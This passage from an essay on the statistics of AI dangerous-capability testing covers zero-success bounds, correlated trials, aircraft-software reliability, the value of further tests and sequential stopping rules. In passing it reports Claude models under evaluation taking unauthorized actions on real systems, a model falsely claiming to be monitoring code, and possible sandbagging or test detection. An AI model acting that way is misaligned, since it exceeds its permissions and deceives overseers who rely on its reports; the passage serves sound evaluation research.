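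At a success rate of 4.9%, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety argument may therefore need a bound much lower than 4.9%. By Kaur's figures, evaluators need 299 straight failures to bound the rate below 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

At 100 million tokens per attempt, 30,000 attempts would use three trillion tokens. The evaluators would also have to build 30,000 different networks, more than a hundred times the number of tasks in METR's suite in early 2026. Samples of this size are practical only when a computer can generate the tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used maths problems generated from templates, with an evaluation size of one million. When a model made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate was 0.00053%. Realistic company networks are much harder to produce in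 bulk than these maths problems.

### When the attempts are not independent

Evaluators are more likely to have six networks and run the model ten times on each. They can still report 60 failures, but the evidence is weaker. If the model lacks a skill that the first network requires, it will probably fail there all ten times, so the last nine runs add little evidence.

The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how strongly this happens. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At 1, all ten runs on a network always end the same way. At 0, repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one. The standard correction is the "design effect", which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With m runs per task, it is:

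design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten runs per task and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Dividing 60 by 5.5 gives 10.9, so the 60 runs carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Using 10.9 as n in the earlier formula raises the bound from 4.9% to about 24%.

The assumed correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 64 times on questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. They found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and question difficulty. Across that range, the bound for the six networks nearly doubles.

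| How the evaluators made the 60 runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 networks, once each | 60 | 4.9% |
| 6 networks, 10 times each, correlation 0.30 | 16 | 17% |
| 6 networks, 10 times each, correlation 0.50 | 11 | 24% |
| 6 networks, 10 times each, correlation 0.77 | 8 | 33% |
| 6 networks, 10 times each, correlation 1 | 6 | 39% |

The evaluators can't estimate the correlation from their own results, because 60 identical failures contain no variation to analyse. They have to use an estimate from tasks on which models sometimes succeed, and it may not apply to their own tasks. The lowest correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA came from a model that answered only 6.6% of the hardest questions correctly.

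Further repeats help much less than new tasks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that, under this correction, repeated runs of one item are worth at most 1/ρ independent runs. At a correlation of 0.5, six networks are therefore worth at most 12 independent runs, however often each is repeated. Running each network 100 times would still leave a bound of about 22%, while testing 600 different networks would lower it to 0.5%.

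The 24% is only a rough figure, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing no successes at all. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which gives each task its own success rate. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 16%. Repeated runs also lower the bound more under this model, to about 9.5% with 100 runs on each network. But the model assumes a particular pattern in how success rates vary between tasks, and results with no successes can't confirm that pattern. A fair report would give both the 24% and the 16%. Both are more than three times the bound that the evaluators would get by treating the 60 attempts as independent.

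Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one attempt. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's definition. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. Company reports can be unclear about this. In a test of harmful replies, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 did worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per reply.

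### When no feasible test is long enough

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. The calculation assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that testers see only the program's inputs and outputs.

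Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independent versions would have. Proving that versions are independent enough takes as much testing as measuring the program's reliability directly.

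Their result is about what testers can demonstrate, so a program might be that reliable without anyone being able to show it. The result also doesn't cover every system. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input. Testing becomes impractical when the number of trials multiplied by the time each one takes is too large.

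Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about what an assessor should believe after testing. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To give it the same chance of running a billion hours, they would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Strong prior confidence shortens the test needed, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure must more or less believe before testing that the program will run that long.

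Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing. If a development method has produced six good products in six attempts, an assessor with no other information should give the seventh a 7/8 probability of being good, which is far short of near-certainty. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they found that it could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

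Their main advice was to change the system instead of testing it for longer. Designers should keep software simple, reuse parts with a good record, and put safety functions in small, separate units. They should also design the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower rate had to have other protection. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, similarly wanted engineers to design systems that formal mathematical methods could check. Butler and Finelli saw two choices, relaxing the requirement or giving up on proving it by experiment, and liked neither.

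*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argued that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. It rejected the view, which some later readers had taken from the earlier work, that nobody could ever demonstrate a rate below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. By then, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and the program that judged each answer were correct.

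### How far an AI model resembles aircraft software

The same arithmetic applies to AI models, with a successful attack in place of a software failure. Results also depend on who uses the system. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies this idea to AI.

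Dependence between trials complicates the interpretation of results in both fields. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assessors who doubt their tests are independent should sometimes be less confident in the software after a perfect run than after a run with a few failures. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence against failures coming in clusters, while a perfect run leaves that possibility open. Evaluators with 60 identical results have a similar problem, since those results can't rule out dependence between the trials.

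Dangerous capabilities are harder to rule out than aircraft failures because an attacker searches for the one prompt or tool that works. Engineers can try to fairly sample the conditions that aircraft software will meet, but a low average success rate across attacks does not limit what the best attack could achieve. Kaur shows mathematically that a test run with no harmful results sets no limit on harm in real use unless something links the test to real use. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, and other people can give it better tools or train it further after the test.

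A mechanical engineer can overload a part and conclude that it will survive ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software generally has no comparable scale of stress. AI evaluators can use task difficulty as a rough one, since models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. A model that fails 60 easy attacks probably can't manage a hard one, even though 60 trials are far too few to show that its success rate on the easy ones is below 1 in 10,000. The argument that a model can't carry out a real attack can therefore be stronger than the binomial bound suggests, provided that the real attack is harder than the tested ones in the relevant ways.

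Company thresholds also rarely require anything like one-in-a-billion assurance. OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical, described earlier, do not include a success rate, so evaluators have to choose one. Ten runs on each of six networks could reasonably rule out a success rate above about a quarter on such tasks, but they would be almost irrelevant to a threshold that covers an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts.

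### The assumptions that link failure to safety

Even the smallest bound applies only to proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a developer who treats a model's failure on such tasks as evidence of safety relies on further assumptions, which regulators should make developers state and defend. It lists three assumptions for existing models and seven for forecasts about future ones. Each can be checked against the six-network test.

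For an existing model, evaluators first assume that they have thought of every way it could cause the harm. All six tests involve taking over a network, so they don't measure whether the model could trick an employee into handing over the database. Barnett and Thiergart think that, with enough expert help, evaluators may be able to justify this assumption for human attackers, though doing so would be difficult for states with large resources. They think the assumption is much harder to justify for an AI system acting on its own, which might find methods that people had missed.

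Evaluators also assume that a model that fails the proxy would fail the real task. The six networks have no active defenders, so they should be easier to attack than a real company's. But an attacker may be able to skip the part where the model gets stuck. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network section of Cooling Tower, which an attacker who already had access to the industrial controls could have skipped.

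The remaining assumption is that the evaluators got the model's best performance. Sixty failures under a token limit could mean that the model is incapable or that the limit was too low, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. For a model acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify the assumption, partly because the model might deliberately underperform.

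Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the capability. This can partly check the proxy and the elicitation. The Last Ones now has such a reference model for attacks on undefended networks, because Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A new model with the same 30% success rate would have only a 2.8% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures would be good evidence that it was weaker at this task. But the 30% also comes from only ten attempts, and the true rate could be as low as 7%. A model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about half the time. Kaur adds that a control overstates the value of the test if the new model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation.

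To forecast a dangerous capability, evaluators also look for a precursor, an easier skill they expect to appear first. Here the precursor could be taking over an undefended network, and the dangerous capability could be taking over a defended one.

| Assumption about future models | What the six-network test shows |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Nothing beyond network takeovers |
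| The proxy measures the precursor | It does, if the simulated networks resemble real undefended ones |
| The precursor has to come first | Nothing; a model might break a defended system through one unknown flaw without managing a long takeover |
| Evaluators got the best performance on the precursor | Unclear, because of the token limit |
| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to react | Nothing; the precursor has not appeared yet |
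| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Nothing; this needs the developer's records on computing, data and training methods |
| Forecasts from the results are accurate | Very little, since 60 zeros contain no trend |

Barnett and Thiergart consider the last assumption unproven because forecasters have no track record yet. They think nobody can currently justify the assumptions about the order of the capabilities and the gap between them. Mythos Preview's jump on Cooling Tower between two versions of the model gives some reason to worry about the gap. Evaluators can improve their forecasts by recording partial progress, as AISI did when it counted completed steps on The Last Ones, because this can reveal a trend even when no model finishes.

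Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the developer's justifications, and regulators to halt development if those justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they would require a very high probability that the assumptions hold. They also argue that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their proposal would probably halt most high-risk development that relied on these tests. People who think a halt would have serious downsides will want a lower standard. The case for making developers publish their assumptions doesn't depend on which standard is right. Barnett and Thiergart agree that the tests are worth running even when the assumptions are weak.

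Littlewood and Strigini suggest including such doubts in the calculation by estimating the probability that each assumption holds and, to be cautious, counting the system as unsafe whenever one fails. Suppose the evaluators are 90% confident in each of the three assumptions about the existing model. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. Building 54 more networks of the same kind and running each of the 60 once could lower the bound from 24% to 4.9%, but would leave that 30% almost unchanged.

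## Deciding whether another round of testing is worth running

Building 54 extra networks would take a lot of work, and whether it is worth doing depends on how the developer would use the result. If the developer would drop an expensive safeguard at a bound of 4.9% but not at 24%, the savings might cover the cost of the networks. If it would keep the safeguard either way, building them would waste money.

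This suggests that, as a general rule, evaluators should continue when a feasible test could change a decision about this model or the next one by enough to justify running it. The rule excludes tests that nobody could run safely and tests whose results wouldn't change what anyone does.

Decision theorists call the benefit of a test its value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this as how much a signal could reduce expected loss (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) if someone used it optimally. People often can't use a result optimally. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that received new evaluation findings every fortnight for five months but changed its production system only three times. Its engineers may have been unable to fix problems as fast as testing found them, in which case more frequent testing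 would have helped very little. Or the firm may have bundled its changes into a few releases.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it. They should also find out whether the decision-maker will act on the score directly or ask experts to interpret it.

### What one more test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its network-attack model is over a threshold, and has to decide whether to add safeguards. If the model is under the threshold, adding safeguards causes a loss of 10 units in money, delay and refused legitimate requests. If the model is over the threshold, leaving them out causes a loss of 100 units. For simplicity, safeguards that turn out to be necessary are counted as causing no loss.

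Without a test, adding safeguards has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Leaving them off has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the developer should add them.

Now suppose the developer can run a test with 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of the models under the threshold and wrongly flags the other 10%. If the test flags the model, the developer adds the safeguards, as it would have done anyway. The test can therefore change the decision only if a clean result lowers the chance of danger enough for the developer to leave the safeguards off. With these costs, the chance would have to fall below 1 in 11, or 9.1%, where the two options have the same expected loss.

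| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a clean result | Best choice after a clean result | Expected loss | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 7 | – |
| 50% | 19% | Add safeguards | 7 | 0 |
| 80% | 8.7% | Leave them off | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 2.3% | Leave them off | 2.2 | 4.8 |

The 80% test misses a fifth of dangerous models, which contributes 0.06 × 100 = 6 to the expected loss. It also wrongly flags a tenth of harmless models, which contributes 0.07 × 10 = 0.7. The total is 6.7, only 0.3 less than the expected loss without testing.

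A clean result on the 50% test lowers the chance of danger from 30% to 19%. But the developer should make the same choice at either probability, so the test has no value for this decision, even if it is free.

A saturated test has the opposite fault. Nearly every recent model scores high on it, so it flags harmless models along with dangerous ones. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous models but clears only 10% of harmless ones. A model with a clean result would still have an 18% chance of being dangerous, so the developer would add safeguards anyway and the test would be worth 0. A harder test that clears 90% of harmless models would be worth 4.8 again. The developer should stop running the old test, and should build the harder one if that costs less than 4.8.

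Anthropic made this kind of change to its tests for automated AI research. Recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of its automated tasks, and in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting those results. It said it would focus on more direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research. It also looked for mistakes in a sample of about 5,600 internal sessions. In one, the model repeatedly said it was monitoring proposed code changes when nothing was running.

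The figure of 4.8 covers only one model. A test that costs 12 to build and almost nothing to run would not be worth building for a single model, but it would recover its cost by the third if the same question arose for each model. If models became too capable for the test after the first two, it would never recover its cost.

These numbers are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If the loss from a missed danger were 1,000 instead of 100, the developer should leave the safeguards off only when the chance of danger is below about 1%. Even the 95% test would then be worth nothing, and a useful test would have to catch about 98% of dangerous models. For the worst harms, a test must catch almost every dangerous model to justify removing safeguards, which strengthens the case for stopping.

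### The case for stopping

If a developer already applies the safeguards for a capability threshold and would keep them after any plausible result, testing for that threshold again won't help it decide whether to use them. Anthropic is in this position with its CB-1 threshold, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether a model crosses this threshold, but it applies the safeguards by default to new models at the public frontier. When the safeguards are in place, it may analyse the threshold in less detail because the answer matters less to the overall risk. With Opus 4.8, it put the effort into better tests for CB-2, a higher threshold that concerns novel weapons. That seems a sensible use of a small number of experts.

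More realistic tests also tend to produce more dangerous material. If a trial shows that a novice can make a pathogen with a model's help, it also produces working instructions for making one. A successful cyber test produces working exploits. Attackers could even use a published score to decide which model is worth stealing.

Tests are also becoming expensive. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that a client had asked EquiStamp, an outside evaluation company, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious vulnerabilities that nobody had published. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said his team would have to buy information about these "zero-day" vulnerabilities on the exploit market to do this responsibly. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against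 the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with 40 challenges, the size of Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million to build.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. They often share one connection to it with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Under those conditions, spending more time on one capability may leave another untested.

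The tests themselves can do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models being evaluated without cyber safeguards gained access to real computer systems or took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Reuters reported that Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

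Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter test environments and closer monitoring help, but it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. If he is right, testing becomes riskier as models improve, and the risk could eventually outweigh the value of the results.

Another round of testing may also add little if the developer has already tested a stronger model. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 to be less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which had been through its full set of chemical and biological evaluations and which it had concluded was below CB-2. If Mythos Preview couldn't substitute for a world-leading weapons specialist, Opus 4.8 presumably can't either. Anthropic therefore ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8 and skipped those that needed human participants, including uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous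 help from the model. Opus 4.8 generally scored lower than Mythos Preview, for example 0.47 against 0.57 on a virology test that includes images.

The worked example supports this reasoning if the comparison is convincing enough. If the comparison lowers the chance of danger from 30% to 1%, the developer would leave off the extra safeguards. Even the 95% test would then be worth nothing, because a positive result would raise the chance to only 8.8%, which is too low to change that decision. But if the comparison lowers the chance only to 5%, the same test is worth 3.8.

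There are reasons to be cautious about how far the comparison lowers it. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview was uncertain, particularly about how much the model could speed up people who already have the expertise. A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one relevant skill, and Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests. Anthropic offered explanations for both results, in one case blaming a grading script for wrongly penalising a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also releasing Opus 4.8 for general access, so many more people would be able to look for gaps in its safeguards. The argument is reasonable for a model that is clearly weaker than another, but a developer can't use it for its most capable model.

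### The case for continuing

Safeguards that protect against one level of capability may be too weak for the next. Suppose the developer has applied the safeguards for the first threshold and thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has reached a higher one. Needless extra safeguards would again mean a loss of 10, and a missed danger would mean a loss of 100. Without a test, the developer should leave the extra safeguards off, with an expected loss of 5. The test that catches only half of dangerous models was worth nothing at the lower threshold, but here it is worth 1.55.

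The two cases differ in what the developer would do without the test. At the lower threshold, it would add safeguards, so only a very convincing clean result could change its decision. At the higher threshold, it would leave them off, and a warning from even a mediocre test can change that. When the 50% test flags a model, the chance of danger rises to 21%, well over the 9.1% at which extra safeguards become worthwhile. A test may therefore be good enough to justify adding safeguards even if it is too weak to justify removing them.

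Developers also need to know what a model can do to design its safeguards. Chan told Transformer that once a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, evaluators have to test whether the developer's countermeasures would stop the model. A filter that blocks requests for known exploits might not stop a model that finds new ones, and the developer would need a capability test to know whether its model can find them.

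Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue for testing both before and after a company adds safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. A model that gives no dangerous help with its safeguards on might be incapable of giving it, or it might be highly capable but well guarded, in which case it becomes dangerous as soon as someone gets past the safeguards.

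A full assessment of one model also gives evaluators a baseline for later ones. Anthropic could test Opus 4.8 less extensively only because it had fully assessed Mythos Preview, a stronger model. If it had stopped testing as soon as the CB-1 safeguards were on, it would not have had that baseline. When a model overtakes Mythos Preview, Anthropic will need to run the full assessment again.

Evaluators can reduce some of the downsides of testing without giving up the tests. When results are hazardous, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends publishing a small subset of the tasks and offering more information to other developers, the government and relevant auditors. The dangerous material would still exist and could leak, but far fewer people would see it.

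Anthropic resumed external cyber testing after putting new safeguards in place, and the incidents also led it to test more. It acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added evaluations that target the behaviour directly. One is a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge that the model can't solve without going beyond its permitted targets.

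The high price of exploits is harder to avoid. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities by searching the open internet. This would save the purchase price, but it would let a model under test act on real systems, the same hazard that had just interrupted testing elsewhere.

Some evaluators want to ease the time pressure by testing during training rather than only just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a smart misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that companies should have to assess risks before each new training run and before using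 a model internally. Earlier testing would give evaluators more time, but results from a partly trained model go out of date as training continues.

European law offers a way to weigh these costs. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and EU law requires regulators to act proportionately. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies this principle to AI tests. Under its approach, a regulator should not require a test if a less burdensome one is at least as effective, or if the burden clearly outweighs the information gained. The regulator should judge the burden relative to the company's size and capacity, and consider how far the company created its own constraints. A shortage of time, for example, would count for less if the company could have chosen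 a later release date.

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, saturated or worrying. Evaluators continue until they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk. In the paper's cyber example, a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains a flaw. If the model succeeds with that much help, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues concede that there is no settled method yet for weighing the information a test provides against the burden it imposes.

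### If a model passes every test

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new AI models, commented on this problem after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. He argued that if a model aces all of a company's numerical tests for some property, either the company should presume that the model has the property or the company needed better tests.

A developer can reply that it made the tests easy on purpose, to detect precursors, the simpler skills that should appear before dangerous ones. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes a description of one set of hacking challenges, according to which consistent success is "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningfully helping with real cyber operations. A model could therefore succeed consistently on these challenges and still lack other skills those operations require.

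This reply answers only half of the dilemma. The company doesn't have to presume that the model is over the threshold, but it now needs a test that can tell the precursor from the danger. The reply also affects safeguards, because in the approach Barnett and Thiergart describe, a developer whose model shows the precursor stops development or deployment until it has taken sufficient precautions. A company that built its tests as an early warning can't treat a pass on all of them as uninformative.

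### Stopping when the answer is welcome

The point at which developers stop testing can bias their results, even if every individual test is sound. Evaluators who get an alarming result look for a broken task or a grading error, fix it and run the test again, but they are more likely to accept a reassuring result. Developers also have an incentive to stop at a reassuring result because delay and extra safeguards cost them money.

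Suppose a model is dangerous, and the developer uses the test that catches 80% of such models. One run has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the developer reruns the test until the model passes, and the runs are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to 36% within two runs and 67% within five. If the developer then reports only the last run, readers can't tell that earlier runs flagged the model.

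Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to effective testing. They say developers close to a deadline often dismiss early warnings as false positives and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. New tests designed for that purpose can make the estimate of danger less accurate.

When evaluators add a new measure after seeing the results, it can be very hard to tell whether they are making a legitimate correction. On a task that involved predicting how well RNA sequences function, Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview across all sequences, 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic then added an analysis of only the top-ranked sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. It reasoned that anyone optimising a sequence would develop only the best candidates,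 and it reported both sets of scores. The reason is plausible, but the first result was awkward, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have looked as hard for a new measure if Opus 4.8 had scored lower on the original one.

Statisticians call the general problem peeking. A researcher recomputes a p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) after every few observations and stops once it falls below 0.05. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who peeks continuously is guaranteed to find a "significant" result eventually, even if there is no effect. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that readers may be unable to detect peeking from the data alone, because they need to know how the data were produced.

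The simplest remedy is for evaluators to write a stopping rule before they start. It should give the number of runs, the token limit, the elicitation methods and the grounds for discarding a run as broken. Anyone can then compare the report with the plan. But a rigid plan wastes money when the answer is obvious early, and it doesn't let evaluators continue when the answer is close.

Sequential methods let evaluators look at the data as often as they like. Many of these methods use an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

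Evaluators could bet against the hypothesis that the network-attack model succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. Suppose they start with a stake of 1 and bet as though the true rate were 1%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. If the stake ever reaches 20, they can reject the hypothesis. The chance of rejecting it when it is true is at most 5%, however often they check the stake.

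If no attempt succeeded, evaluators would need 32 failures. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 29, so checking the results after every run requires three extra runs. A single success would raise the requirement to 56 failures, but evaluators could continue after it without invalidating the result, which the fixed test doesn't allow. The calculation assumes independent attempts on a fair sample of networks, so it doesn't correct for repeating a few networks many times.

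Evaluators can apply the same idea to an ordinary benchmark score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) constructs ranges for the score that remain valid no matter when evaluators stop testing. It uses earlier models' answers to predict how the new model will do and to choose which questions to ask next. The ranges remain valid even if the predictions are bad.

In much dangerous capability testing, experts try an approach, study the result and decide what to try next. Zhou and colleagues analyse this kind of search in audits that look for weaknesses in AI systems. They found that an auditor can sometimes establish a weakness after as few as 20 observations. Passing a system takes longer because the auditor has to set a budget for the search in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before that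 budget is spent. To pass the system early, the auditor would have to assume that the rest of the search would also find nothing.

The same asymmetry should hold when experts search for a prompt or tool that makes an attack work. They can stop early if they find one, but they have to finish the planned search before reporting that they found none.

Whether a model passes also depends on how well auditors search for weaknesses. In simulations, auditors who used sampling plans set in advance often passed a model with a deliberate weakness in chemistry. Those passes accurately described the particular audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake them for evidence that the model was robust. Sequential methods remove the bias from choosing when to stop, but they don't make up for a weak search or prevent evaluators from discarding a run after seeing the result.

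### How testing effort affects the delay in detecting a danger

The value of a test for the next model is harder to calculate because nobody knows how quickly the danger will grow. Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a simple mathematical model. In it, danger is a number from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and AI systems become one unit more dangerous at each step. Evaluators can't see the true level, so they estimate it as the highest level any test has detected so far. This estimate tends to lag behind the true level.

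Testing effort determines the detection rate, r, which is how readily the tests catch a system at each level of danger. If r is constant, the chance that evaluators still haven't noticed the crossing when the true level has reached y is:

chance of a miss = e^(−r(y − 5))

Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with weak testing that has a quarter of its detection rate. Rates of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing reproduce their results. They also consider a case where the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build tests for more severe dangers.

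| Testing | Average delay, if detected | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 steps | Almost 0 |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Strong, then drops off | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak, then drops off | 1.27 steps | 40% |

Weak testing does fairly well as long as it continues, but once it drops off, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%. The average delay appears to improve, from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because many crossings that would have been detected late are now missed, and the average leaves those out.

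If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops off, the chance of a miss is over 80%, even for the developer that tested strongly at first. A company could be in this position if it applied the safeguards for one threshold, let its tests saturate and built nothing that could detect the next one.

Putting all the effort into severe dangers also has drawbacks. When Bova and colleagues reversed the detection rates, so that serious testing began only above level 6, the average delay grew by about one step. Evaluators also had little idea how dangerous systems were becoming until one crossed the threshold, and might have been unprepared when it did. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

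The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that tests never give false alarms and that one scale can capture all danger. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they found it difficult to infer detection rates from real evaluations. A company therefore can't use the model to decide how much to spend on its next test. The model is more useful for deciding when to start building good tests. A developer that delays has to spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger, and has fewer past results to guide where it looks first.

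## Choosing new tests when the standard ones no longer inform

Reusing existing tasks is usually the cheapest way to continue testing. If the results don't settle whether the model has a dangerous capability, evaluators can build harder tasks, run trials with people, or study how the model performs in real work. Records of real work can be cheap to collect, but they don't exist until people have started using the model.

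### Getting more from the same test

How evaluators can use an old test depends on why it stopped being informative. If the model failed most of the tasks, they can check whether a bigger budget, better tools or further training would change the result. If it passed nearly all of them, more effort can't raise the score much, so they have to look at how it passed.

After a failure, the simplest step is to raise the token limit. Evaluators could run the network-attack model at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens and compare how many steps it completes. If the number levels off between the last two, more tokens probably wouldn't change the verdict. The model could still have the capability, though, because the software around it may be limiting its performance, for example by discarding notes it needs later. If the number is still climbing, as it was for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones,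 the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Ten attempts at the highest limit can use a billion tokens, a hundred times as many as ten attempts at the lowest.

Evaluators can also change that software, which gives the model its tools and instructions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares two such systems, because METR was moving from its own, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI had built. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different scores on the tasks, and both did better in Vivaria. When METR ran three models on its enlarged set of tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same horizons.

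So swapping one competent general-purpose system for another may change the result little compared with measurement noise. But a determined attacker would look for the best possible tools for a particular attack, which METR wasn't trying to do. Evaluators who want to rule out an attack need to search about as hard as the attacker would.

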